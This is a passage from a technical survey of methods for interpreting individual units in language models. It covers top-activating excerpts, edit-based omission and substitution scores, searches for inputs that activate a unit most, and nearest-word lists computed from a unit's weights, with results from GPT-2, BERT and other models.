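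Some directions did have a meaning that held across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of unit-token pairs, against 1.7 percent by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9 percent of pairs, which is still far above chance because the 1.7 percent baseline is for only one corpus. The tokens that showed these trends in the most units included the quotation mark, "can" and "is". Few people would notice that "can" was slightly more frequent in ten sentences if the sentences were also all about songs.

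### What a clear pattern still establishes

These results apply less directly to the units studied in the rest of this field, because Bolukbasi and colleagues examined entries of a summary vector in the final layer, not feed-forward units. Such entries, like those of the residual stream, have little special status, so it is not very surprising that they did no better than random directions. Feed-forward units are more likely to be individually meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and saw signs of the same illusion, but they did not study those layers in full.

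Any top-k list has the problem of depending on its corpus, though, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora. Sampling from the kind of text the model learned from also helps. Gerstner and Schütze did this by taking a random subset of Dolma, a public collection of training text. Such a sample is broader than a corpus of only questions or only novels, but the strongest theme can still fill the list and leave out all the others.

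One reasonable defence of top-k lists is that a clear pattern shows that the model detects something, even if the unit also does other things. Suppose one Quora question in a thousand asks what a song means. The chance of finding seven such questions among ten random ones is less than one in a billion billion. If a unit's top ten contains seven, its activation must be related to something about those questions, and the model must somehow represent them differently from the rest. The odds remain tiny even after allowing for all the other themes a reader might have noticed. Looser themes, such as "science", are weaker evidence because ten random sentences can easily share one.

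This defence is sound, but it supports a claim about the model more than one about the unit. The random directions in BERT also had clear themes, which were real evidence that BERT groups similar sentences together, but they gave no reason to think that BERT uses those directions for anything. From 20 excerpts, a researcher can learn a lot about whether a model distinguishes chess games from other text, but little about what would change if the unit were missing.

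### Choosing the units

A paper could use an ideal sample of excerpts for every unit it shows and still misrepresent units in general if those units are atypical. Karpathy and colleagues picked their quotation and line-length cells by hand, and later papers have also tended to show their clearest cases. Researchers can now choose from millions of units. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced in November 2026 that the site had added 8.6 million from nine models.

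No one could look at every unit, so some selection is unavoidable. Sajjad and colleagues list ways to make a shortlist, such as looking for units whose activations vary unusually much or little, or skipping units that never activate. However, what is true of the shortlisted units may not be true of the others.

A large enough search will also find impressive units by luck. Suppose one random direction in a thousand produces 20 excerpts with a perfectly clear theme. If the units in Llama-3-8B were no better than random directions, a search through all 458,752 would still find about 460 such units.

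OpenAI's project shows roughly how rare the best examples are. GPT-4 wrote a description for each of 307,200 units in GPT-2, and an automatic test scored how well each description predicted the unit's activations. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 units, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and it described most of these units as "not very interesting". A gallery of units that are both interesting and well explained would therefore cover a small fraction of 1 percent of the model's units.

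### What a fair report includes

Readers can allow for hand-picked examples if they know how many units the researchers searched. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of the last feed-forward layer in GPT-2, names 27 units that can be read individually and classifies about 3,040 others as entangled. The named units are less than 1 percent of the layer, but readers might have thought them typical without the second number.

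*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) likewise labels the units in its table as selected and gives the pool size, 4,096 per layer. Other researchers had already found two of the units by hand, which makes it less likely that the automated search was picking up noise. For each unit, a language model wrote prompts that should activate it and prompts that should not, and the descriptions were right 75 percent of the time. However, the units came from a small model trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, which makes them easier to read than units in ordinary models.

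Readers learn more about the typical unit from a random sample than from selected examples, however many there are. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used 100 random learned features from an image model. Four people and two AI models rated pictures meant to show what each feature responds to. They didn't know which of three methods had produced each picture, which matters because people who expect a pattern are more likely to find one. To test whether the features themselves are special, researchers would also have to include pictures for random directions, without telling the raters which ones they were.

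Comparisons with random directions have had mixed results since 2021. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied OpenAI's automatic test to the small model Pythia-70M and reports that learned features scored higher than every baseline tried. More recently, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments in which sparse autoencoders with directions frozen at random values came close to trained ones on several automatic scores. A high score therefore means little unless readers also know how untrained directions score under the same procedure.

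Bolukbasi and colleagues did all of this on a small scale. They chose units at random, reported how many they used, compared them with random directions and did not tell the annotators which sentences were random. The main obstacle to doing this on a larger scale is the cost of paying annotators. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces that cost for image models with importance sampling, which shows annotators more of the inputs that most affect the estimate and then weights each rating to correct for the imbalance. This made labelling about 30 times cheaper. Together with other savings, it cut the estimated cost of a study of five explanation methods from $108,000 to $720.

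The same correction would make a banded display of excerpts easier to interpret. For the invented unit, the four chess excerpts represent 50 firings each, while the eight excerpts from ordinary lists represent an average of about 11,000 each. If the viewer printed the number of firings next to each band, readers could see the unit's strongest activations without mistaking them for its usual ones.

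## Finding which words in the context made a unit fire

When a display shows the token "play" in full colour, the unit may be responding to the word itself, to one of its senses, to the theatre as a topic, or to the word that is likely to come next. Looking at more top-activating excerpts will rarely show which explanation is right, because passages about the theatre tend to fit all four. A researcher needs texts for which the explanations predict different activations, and can find some in the corpus and make others by editing.

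### One word in five sentences

Suppose a unit has the activations below at "play", the last word of each text. (The numbers are invented.)

| Text | Activation at "play" | What the text adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlet is a play | 6.0 | Theatrical sense, with "by" a likely next word |
| The actors bowed at the end of the play | 5.6 | Theatrical sense, with "by" an unlikely next word |
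| Behind the stage, the actors let their children play | 0.4 | Theatrical topic but a different sense |
| The children ran to the park to play | 0.2 | Different topic and different sense |
| The quarterback hurt his knee on the next play | 0.3 | A noun, but in a sporting sense |

A unit that responded to the word "play" alone would fire in all five texts. A unit for the topic would fire when the actors' children play behind the stage, and probably on "stage" and "actors" too. If the unit promoted "by" as the next word, it should be much weaker in the text where the actors bow, because a full stop is more likely to follow there. The quarterback text is needed because the two strong activations fall on "play" as a noun and the two weak ones in the texts about children fall on it as a verb. Without the quarterback text, the unit could be one for "play" as a noun.

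The theatrical sense is therefore the best explanation, though five texts cannot rule out all the other explanations. If the unit also fires on "opera" and "musical", for example, it responds to stage works in general. Most of the evidence here comes from the low activations, which a page of top excerpts does not show.

*Darkness Visible* describes a unit in GPT-2 that fires on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause but does not fire at clause boundaries. The unit fires on 88.4 percent of tokens, so a reader learns more from the uncoloured tokens than from the coloured ones.

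### Earlier words and later words

The texts in the table stop at "play" because attention in a left-to-right model uses only the current and earlier tokens, so later words cannot affect the activation there. A unit's activation can differ between "The play ran for two years" and "The play gained forty yards" only at a token after "play", such as "yards".

*NeuronScope* (2026), which uses language models to describe units, includes this rule in its instructions and tells the model to base descriptions only on the words before the one where the unit fires. This is slightly too strict, because that word also affects the activation.

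In BERT, which reads in both directions, "yards" can change the activation at "play", so a researcher has to test the words on both sides.

### Omission and substitution scores

Sentences found in a corpus differ in many ways at once. Editing allows a researcher to change one word and leave the rest alone. The effect of changing word i is

score(i) = 1 − a(edited text) / a(original text),

where a is the activation at the highlighted token. This is an omission score if the edit deletes the word and a substitution score if it replaces the word with another. In the sentence about the actors' bow, the original activation is 5.6. Suppose that replacing "actors" with "soldiers" lowers it to 1.4. The score is then 1 − 1.4/5.6 = 0.75, which means that the unit has lost three quarters of its activation. A score of 0 means no change, and a negative score means that the activation rose. The ratio is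 unreliable if the original activation is close to zero, and the plain difference is safer in that case.

Deleting a word moves every later token one place to the left and often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing it avoids the shift, but the score then depends on the replacement. If replacing "actors" with "performers" gives an activation of 5.5, the score for "actors" is only 0.02, even though the word matters, because the synonym activates the unit about as strongly.

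Single edits can also mislead when words act together. In "On stage, the actors began the play", either "stage" or "actors" might be enough to indicate the theatre. Deleting just one would then change almost nothing, so both would score near 0, even though deleting both would stop the unit from firing. If the unit needs both words, each scores near 1, so the scores can't be read as shares of the unit's activation. Testing pairs solves this for short texts, but a 100-word text has 4,950 pairs to test.

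The omission score comes from *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016). The paper defined it for a whole layer, as 1 minus the cosine between the layer's vectors at the end of the sentence with and without a given word. The network had two halves that read photo captions, one predicting features of the photo and the other predicting the next word.

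For one caption, the photo half retrieved a picture of a pizza on a plate. When Kádár and colleagues removed "pizza", it retrieved a table of salad-like dishes. The same word could score differently depending on its grammatical role. Several nouns scored high as the subject of a sentence but low as the second of two nouns joined by "and". "Water" scored high even as a modifier, probably because a water balloon looks quite unlike other balloons.

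A score for a whole layer cannot show which units a word affects. To study single units, Kádár and colleagues listed the contexts that activated a unit most and plotted its activation word by word along captions. One unit's activation rose moderately at "broccoli", fell at "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". Its top contexts all contained several foods, which suggests that it responds to a food that follows another food. Deleting "broccoli" and measuring the unit again at "potatoes" would test this directly.

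### Context spread over many words

Some units respond to the general character of a text, so no single word has much effect. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found such units in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six attention heads there spread their attention widely over the earlier text and depend only weakly on what it contains. Their combined effect on a unit is roughly

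Σ p_i × c(x_i),

where p_i is the weight on position i, and c(x_i) is the contribution of the token at that position. Gibson calculated c for every token in the vocabulary from the model's weights and a single sample text, which set the scale.

For unit 704, the tokens with the highest contributions include "UK", "favour" and "Labour", and those with the lowest include "color", "mom" and "Texas". The unit separates Commonwealth from American English. Highlighting may therefore colour "the", which both varieties share, even though the spelling and place names before it caused the activation.

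Gibson tested the formula by putting "the" at each position in turn without changing the rest of the text, so that differences in the result came from the context, not the current word. Across the context-sensitive units, the predicted and actual contributions of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95 on 1,000 web texts. The formula did worse on the Bible, where very common words such as "the" make up an unusual share of the text.

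Deleting "favour" from a long passage of British prose removes only one of many contributions to the unit's activation, so the word's omission score will be small even if the unit depends heavily on context. A researcher can measure that dependence by replacing a longer stretch of text.

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) measured how long earlier words affect each unit in the top layer of an LSTM. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". They replaced the first part with passages from elsewhere in the novel, kept the second, and measured how quickly each unit's activation returned to what it had been with the original opening. The difference between the two activations halved in under three words for about 70 percent of the 635 units they could measure, and took more than seven words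 to halve for about 13 percent.

An opening that ended in a full stop had little effect on most units. Chien and colleagues also shuffled the opening's words. The individual words accounted for much of the effect, but the opening affected several units for longer when its words were in their original order.

*Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) describes a finer version of this test, which shuffles a sentence in blocks of one to seven words. Larger blocks preserve more of the nearby context. The paper applies the test to whole vectors, but the method would also work for a single unit. If a unit stays active when five-word blocks are shuffled but not when single words are, it probably depends on a phrase.

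The figures from Chien and colleagues may not apply to transformers, which can retrieve information directly from distant positions. Sentence boundaries seem to matter in transformers too. Liu and Ding's *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers* compared models' predictions from nearby words with their predictions from the full context, and found that sentence boundaries strongly affected how much earlier text the models used. However, the study measured predictions, not individual units.

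Style is harder to remove than a word or an opening clause. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model rewrite a document to remove one learned feature, with instructions to preserve the document's meaning, length, tone and other aspects of style. This produces more natural text than deletion does. However, the rewriting model works from a written description of the feature, so if the feature's activation barely falls, the description may be wrong or the rewrite may be incomplete.

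### Neuron to Graph

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated these edits for all 18,432 feed-forward units in a six-layer transformer. For each unit, the program takes ten of the top excerpts on Neuroscope and finds the token in each where the unit's activation is highest. It removes the rest of the text, then restores the earlier tokens one at a time, moving left, until the activation is at least half its original value.

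The program then replaces each remaining token with a meaningless padding token and calculates a substitution score. Where the score is high, it also tries plausible substitutes from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and keeps those that preserve at least half of the activation. Recording these alternatives to important words partly deals with the synonym problem.

The program puts the results into a tree that starts at the firing token and branches backwards through the context the unit depends on, with blanks where any token works. One unit fires at the end of "category: reptiles" and also depends on an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific names such as "Gekkonidae". As the program restored the context, the activation jumped at each "idae".

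Researchers can search the trees for units with a particular behavior, such as firing on "everyone" after "except". This kind of search works poorly on raw excerpts because they contain many irrelevant words. Foote and colleagues searched for trees with the same token in both the context and the firing position, and found a unit that fires on repeated sequences, almost regardless of which tokens they contain.

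A tree can also predict where a unit will fire in new text. Foote and colleagues tested this on the other ten top excerpts for each unit, counting the unit as firing on a token if its activation there was above half of its maximum. They reported precision (the share of predicted firings that were correct), recall (the share of actual firings that the tree predicted) and F1, which combines the two.

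| | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the tree | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Recall of the tree | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| F1 of the tree | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| F1 of a list of firing tokens, ignoring context | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Context improved the predictions in both layers, but the trees became much less accurate towards the end of the model. Foote and colleagues explain that later units respond to more abstract ideas, which many different words can express, while a tree can only match exact tokens. Even these scores probably overstate the trees' accuracy, because the model has an activation function designed to make units easier to interpret, and the test excerpts, like those used to build the trees, contain the units' strongest activations.

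### Searching for the text that activates a unit most

Editing excerpts cannot reveal a trigger that none of them contains. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) instead searched for the five-word input that would activate a unit most. They followed the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the activation, and gradually forced the input towards real words.

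They rebuilt the network that Kádár and colleagues had studied. The unit they labelled "race" is the network's score for "race" as the next word, not a hidden unit. The corpus phrase that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45. The search reached 13.32 with "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they". This showed that the unit also responds to motorbikes, which, like horses, make "race" a likely next word.

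The search also showed which words were in the corpus phrases only because English grammar requires them. For one unit in the photo half, the best corpus phrase was "goalie outfit throwing a ball". The search found "footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat", which activated the unit more strongly and has no "a".

But nobody writes like this, so a unit's response to such text may reveal little about its role in ordinary language. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) went further and allowed inputs that did not correspond to any word. These gave an average activation of 42.5, whereas the best single real word for each unit averaged 1.28, about 3 percent as much. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that interpretations based on words miss most of what a unit encodes. But BERT receives only real tokens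 in normal use, so its units may never reach those higher activations. The comparison also tested words one at a time, and a phrase might have activated the units more strongly.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, tried to keep the text natural by maximising

activation − λ × average surprise per token,

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the token. A larger λ favours more natural text. Their method maintains eight 12-token prompts, each with a different λ. At every step it uses gradients to choose promising single-token replacements, tries 32 for each prompt, and keeps the best result for each λ. The user gets a range of prompts, from natural ones with modest activations to garbled ones with high activations.

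Pythia-12B has a unit that fires on "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and even the misspelling "exmaple". It fires more strongly still on odd combinations such as "i.e. for example", which a corpus search did not find. Activations above 5 nearly always involved examples, but many other kinds of text produced weaker activations.

Thompson and colleagues also colour each token by how much replacing it lowers the activation, which highlighting by activation does not show. They try 32 replacements at each position. The colour shows the largest drop in activation from any of these replacements, and the height of a bar shows the smallest. In the invented sentence about the actors' bow, "actors" would have a strong colour because replacing it with "soldiers" removes most of the activation, but a short bar because replacing it with "performers" removes almost none. A strong colour with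 a tall bar means that the exact token matters. Because the method replaces only one token at a time, it can miss words that act together.

The search has the same weakness. If a word consists of two tokens, changing only one may break the word, so the search cannot reach a better word that differs in both. In 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation found for the "example" unit ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A single unsuccessful run is therefore weak evidence that no stronger trigger exists.

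*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having other models change several tokens at once. In one version, GPT-4o periodically suggests variations on the current prompts. In another, the tokens with the highest activations stay fixed while a second model rewrites most of the text around them. The second version beat the strongest corpus excerpts for 96.9 percent of the learned features compared. It also showed that Neuronpedia's description of a feature that mostly fires on the number "1" was misleading.

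*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) runs several searches separately to keep them from all settling on versions of the same prompt. It reached higher activations than fluent dreaming for 78.6 percent of 486 learned features in Gemma 2 2B, although natural wording did not count in the comparison.

Cardoso and colleagues also question whether natural wording helps readers. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features. Adding a penalty for unnatural text to an older search method did not make its prompts noticeably easier to interpret, while prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer. However, the raters could see an explanation of each feature and its top excerpts. Recognising a known pattern in garbled text is easier than discovering one, so natural wording may still help a researcher who does not yet know what a unit responds to.

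## Listing the words nearest to a unit's weights

Highlighting, editing and searching for strong inputs all require running text through the model, whereas a nearest-word list needs only the weights. The researcher takes one weight vector w from a unit and a vocabulary table with a row u_t for each token t, calculates

s_t = w · u_t

for every token, sorts the tokens by s_t and prints the ten or so at each end. In GPT-2 Small, which has 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 entries, this takes about 39 million multiplications, or a fraction of a second on a laptop.

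The arithmetic is simple, but the researcher has to choose which vector to compare with which table, how to allow for normalisation, and how to measure nearness. Different choices can give different words for the same unit.

### Choosing the vector and the table

| Unit's vector | Vocabulary table | What the list approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector | Unembedding | Tokens whose scores the unit raises or lowers |
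| Input vector | Embedding | Current tokens that would activate the unit, mainly in the first layers |
| Input vector | Unembedding | Predictions already in the stream that would activate the unit, mainly in later layers |

A gated unit has two input vectors, so it has two input lists. Avrahamy and colleagues used the gate vector for most of their tests because the gate's output is mostly positive, which makes its list easier to interpret.

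GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the last two rows of the table give the same list for that model. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, warns that Llama 3, DeepSeek V3 and most other recent models have two separate matrices, and doubts whether the method carries over to them. The method can work on these models if the chosen matrix suits the layer's depth. Avrahamy and colleagues used the unembedding matrix on layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the residual stream is most similar to unembedding vectors.

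GPT-2 normalises the stream just before the unembedding step. It subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned number called its gain. An entry with a gain of 0.1 counts a tenth as much as one with a gain of 1, so a list made from the raw table can depend on entries that barely affect the prediction. To account for the gains and the mean subtraction, the researcher multiplies each column of the unembedding table by the matching gain, then subtracts each row's mean. The division needs no correction because it scales the unit's effect on every token by the same factor, which doesn't change the order of the list.

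Many researchers skip the correction. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, argue that normalisation changes only a vector's length and not its direction. That is true of the division, but the gains can change the direction. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, compared the top 30 tokens for each unit in GPT-2 with and without normalisation. On average, the tokens in both lists made up 64.5 percent of all the tokens that appeared in either. Two lists with that much overlap share 23 or 24 of their 30 tokens. The general theme would usually stay the same, but an interpretation that rests on two or three particular words might not hold.

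### Dot product, cosine and Euclidean distance

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine depends only on their directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between their endpoints, so a smaller value means a closer match. Suppose that w = (1, 0) and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Vector | Dot product with w | Cosine | Distance from w | Distance from 2w |
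|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| money | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.60 | 4.47 | 4.12 |
| bank | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| loan | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The order is "money", "bank", "loan" by dot product and the reverse by cosine. "Money" points well away from w, but its vector is long enough to give it the largest dot product. Euclidean distance gives the same order as cosine here, but doubling w would put "bank" first. Doubling w would not change the order by dot product or cosine.

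The dot product is the right measure for an output list because the model uses it to score tokens. If two token vectors point in the same direction, the unit has a larger effect on the score of the token with the longer vector.

For an input list, however, the cosine with the layer's gains multiplied into w is closer to what the unit would compute if the stream held only a token's embedding. The model also normalises the stream before each feed-forward layer, and that division would remove the effect of the embedding's length. McCormick gets much the same result by passing the whole vocabulary through the layer's normalisation before comparing it with the input vectors.

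Euclidean distance suits neither list, partly because it depends on the length of w, which can be arbitrary. In a gated unit, for example, doubling w_in and halving w_out doesn't change the unit's behaviour.

### Reading an output list

The direct change in a token's score is the unit's activation times s_t. With the vectors above, an activation of 0.5 raises the score of "money" by 1.5, "bank" by 1 and "loan" by 0.5.

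The softmax computes probabilities only from the differences between scores, so raising a token's score does not guarantee it a higher probability. If the model would otherwise give "money" and "loan" a probability of 50 percent each, this unit would move them to 73 and 27 percent. "Loan" loses almost half its probability even though the unit raises its score and it appears on the list as a promoted word. Only the token at the top of the list is certain not to lose probability.

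A negative activation reverses the order, so the researcher needs both ends of the list. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Qwen3-0.6B, a small gated model. One unit in layer 22 has "heed", "stable" and the fragment "vation" among its top tokens, and mostly swear words at the bottom. It promotes swearing when its activation is negative, which someone who read only the top of the list would miss. The sign can matter in ungated models too. In GPT-2, whose GELU activations dip only slightly below zero, Geva and colleagues sometimes found units with negative activations among the ten that contributed most to a layer's output.

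### Reading an input list

An input list shows which tokens would activate the unit most if the stream consisted of a single token's embedding. This is nearly true at the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2, because the model has added only a position vector and the first attention layer's output to the embedding. The embedding becomes a smaller part of the stream with each later layer.

A token's vector may also change form early in the model. Neel Nanda has suggested that the first feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small acts as an extension of the embedding table, and that later layers mostly use its output to identify the current token. He described the evidence as only tentative. If he is right, an input list for a later unit compares the unit's weights with the wrong vectors, and the list could be meaningless even if the unit responds to one particular word.

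Dar and colleagues extended nearest-word lists from output vectors to all of a transformer's weights, and they partly defend input lists. They treat the stream as a sum of updates that each stand for a concept, such as a group of related words. On this view, an input list shows which of these concepts the unit detects, if the updates resemble word vectors.

A unit's reading of the stream also equals a weighted sum of the stream's scores for all tokens, with a coefficient for each token. The unit's coefficients come from a pseudo-inverse of the vocabulary table, a matrix that undoes the conversion to scores. But the sum is exact only when it includes all 50,000 or so coefficients, and Dar and colleagues found that the largest few represented a vector poorly. Plain dot products did better in GPT-2 Medium. Input lists use dot products because they work for short lists, though the model's arithmetic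 doesn't require them.

McCormick made both kinds of list for every unit in GPT-2 Small. Many input lists were groups of synonyms or related words, especially in the first layer, while far fewer output lists made sense. Units rarely had two readable lists, and when they did, the lists usually had similar meanings. The few exceptions include a first-layer unit with "pop" on its input list and "balloon" on its output list, and a unit near the end of the model that links "baseball" to "player". These are informal impressions without counts, and McCormick also noticed that a unit with a clear topic on its input list could fire on words unrelated to that topic.

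### Keys, values and the next word

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) began the systematic study of these vectors in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They called the input vector a key because it matches certain texts, and the output vector a value because the unit contributes it when the key matches. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses these terms for the same vectors.

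The 2020 study used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 units per layer. To find out what the keys matched, graduate students read the 25 sentence openings that most activated each of 160 randomly chosen units. They found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the openings often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found patterns just as readily for random directions in BERT, so the students' findings are better evidence about the model as a whole than about its individual units.

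Geva and colleagues then checked whether the values matched the keys. For each of the 65,536 units, they compared the top word on its output list with the word that followed the text that activated it most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 onwards, reaching 3.5 percent.

They compared this with 0.0004 percent, the rate for a word picked at random from the model's vocabulary of about 268,000. That baseline is very easy to beat because some words are much more common than others. "The" is roughly one in twenty words of English prose, so always guessing "the" might have matched about as often as the units did.

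The individual matches are more convincing than the average. The top word on the list for one unit in layer 15 is "part", which was the next word in 92 percent of the unit's top 50 texts, including one that reads "owing in large part". Geva and colleagues also looked at the 100 units whose lists were most dominated by one word. All but three were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 of the 100 had at least one match among their top 50 texts.

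The method may find no matches in the lower layers because those layers represent words differently from the unembedding table. It assumes that every layer uses the same representation as the table, which Geva and colleagues themselves call naive. If that assumption is wrong, the lower layers' lists can't be interpreted without a correction like those researchers have developed for activation vectors in the middle layers.

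### How many of the words fit together

An output list can be meaningful without predicting the exact next word. In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues gave graduate students the top 30 tokens for 10 random units per layer, for a total of 160 units in the Wikipedia model and 120 in GPT-2. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens. They did the same for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and for the summed output of whole layers.

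| Share of the top 30 tokens that fit a pattern | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single units | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

(The figures for units and layers leave out patterns made up of punctuation and very common words.)

The lists for real units clearly contained more patterns than those for random vectors, a better result than Bolukbasi and colleagues got from top sentences in BERT. The difference was even larger for patterns of meaning. In GPT-2, 24.9 percent of the tokens on units' lists belonged to such a pattern, compared with 4 percent on random vectors' lists. In the Wikipedia model, every pattern in the random lists was a set of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary.

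These percentages are shares of tokens, not of units. A figure of 55 percent could mean that about half the tokens in every list made sense, or that about half the lists made complete sense and the others made none. The study therefore does not show how many units have a coherent list, although people sometimes remember it as showing this.

The shares ranged from about 40 to 70 percent across the layers of the Wikipedia model and from 20 to 65 percent in GPT-2. Lists in the lower layers of the Wikipedia model were therefore often coherent, even though their top words had almost never matched the next word in 2020. Related words near the top of a lower-layer unit's list may reflect real structure, but they don't reliably indicate what the model will predict.

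Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed patterns because the words appeared without context. A sample annotation supports this. The list for one unit includes "front", "rear", "aft", "anterior" and "posterior", and the annotator marked 24 of the 30 words as positions or directions, but not "hind". The dictionary definition supplied with "hind" described a kind of spotted fish, so the annotator apparently missed the sense that fits the other words. Because a list has only one entry for each spelling, the reader has to guess which sense of an ambiguous word is relevant.

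Geva and colleagues also tested whether the lists predicted what units do. In less than five minutes, they found ten units in a larger GPT-2 model with words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful" near the top of their lists. They fixed the activations of these units at 3 while the model continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. Doing the same with ten units drawn at random from those whose lists an automatic tool had rated as non-toxic lowered the share only to 52.7 percent. Reading the lists seems to have helped the researchers choose effective units, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting text.

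### Comparing input and output lists

If the input vector detects a topic and the output vector promotes related words, a unit's two lists should overlap. Dar and colleagues compared the top 100 tokens on each list in GPT-2 Medium and found that about 5 percent of units had at least 15 tokens on both. These pairs of lists often covered a single topic, such as months, the media or organs of the body. For the other 95 percent, any connection between the two lists is weaker or involves different words, as with "pop" and "balloon".

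Dar and colleagues also tested whether the vocabulary is a useful way to describe weights in general. In one experiment, they compared two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Individual units do not correspond between such models, and matching the layers by their raw weights gave an apparently random result. When they first converted each weight vector into scores over the vocabulary, layers mostly matched those at the same depth in the other model.

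In another experiment, they fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then made word lists from the changes in the weights. Many of the lists for the feed-forward layers' input vectors contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the lists for the output vectors did not. This makes sense, since the classifier had to detect opinions but no longer had to predict words. It also shows that a unit's input list can contain information that its output list lacks.

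### The " an" unit in GPT-2

The best-known example of a readable output vector came from a search for how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model has not yet produced. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) used a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree that ends "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave the token " an" (with its leading space) a probability of 64 percent. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", " a" became more likely than " an".

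They then ran the lemon prompt again, each time replacing one unit's activation with its value from the apple prompt. Replacing the activation of unit 892 in layer 31 restored 50 percent of the original difference between the scores of " an" and " a". Replacing the activations of the whole layer restored 49 percent, so the layer's other units contributed nothing useful on balance.

Miller and Neo found the unit before they looked at its weights. Its output vector had a far higher dot product with " an" than with nearly any other token, and the other outliers were "An", " An" and "an". They also ran 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. " an" was the top prediction more often when the unit's activation was higher, and always at the highest activations. For this unit, the weights, the excerpts and an intervention all support the same interpretation, which is rare.

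Miller and Neo next worked in the opposite direction, from weights to behaviour. They looked for pairs of a unit and a token in which each was the other's best match by a wide margin. In the five clearest pairs, the unit's activation closely tracked how often the model predicted the token. An earlier search with a looser rule had led them to a unit for " though", whose activation was a poor guide to when the model predicted that word. The unit also promoted " however", which they would have seen if they had read further down its list of nearest words.

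A reader objected to Miller and Neo's use of the dot product to compare units, because a network can shrink a unit's output vector and make up for it with a larger activation. They replied that the dot product measures the actual effect on the score. This is true only for a given activation. The length of the output vector affects the ranking of units for one token, though not the ranking of tokens for one unit. A fair comparison between units would multiply each dot product by the unit's typical activation, which requires running text through the model.

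### Readable lists at different depths

Having people read the lists is slow. In the 2022 study, it took 8.5 minutes per unit on average, so annotating all 36,864 units of GPT-2 Small would take more than 5,000 hours. Later work has used a statistic called kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest:

kurtosis = average of ((s_t − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3.

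A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of zero, and random vectors give values close to that. If ten tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 have scores 20 standard deviations above the mean, those ten alone add about 32 to the kurtosis.

Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the kurtosis of output vectors in OLMo-2-7B over 4 trillion tokens of training. It started near zero, rose sharply early in training and ended highest in the final layers and around layers 15 to 20. Several other model families showed a similar pattern, with the highest values in the middle-to-late and final layers. The model therefore learns the structure that makes output lists readable, and some layers have more of it than others.

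High kurtosis means that a few words in a list score well above the rest, but those words may be unrelated. The evidence linking high kurtosis to related words comes from units that other researchers had already identified as standing for a single concept. The median unit of this kind had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random units from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B. But a few tokens with abnormally long vectors can also produce a high value, and a unit with a mixed list may combine several concepts that a researcher could separate. Kurtosis is useful for deciding which lists to read first, but researchers still have to read them to judge whether the words are related.

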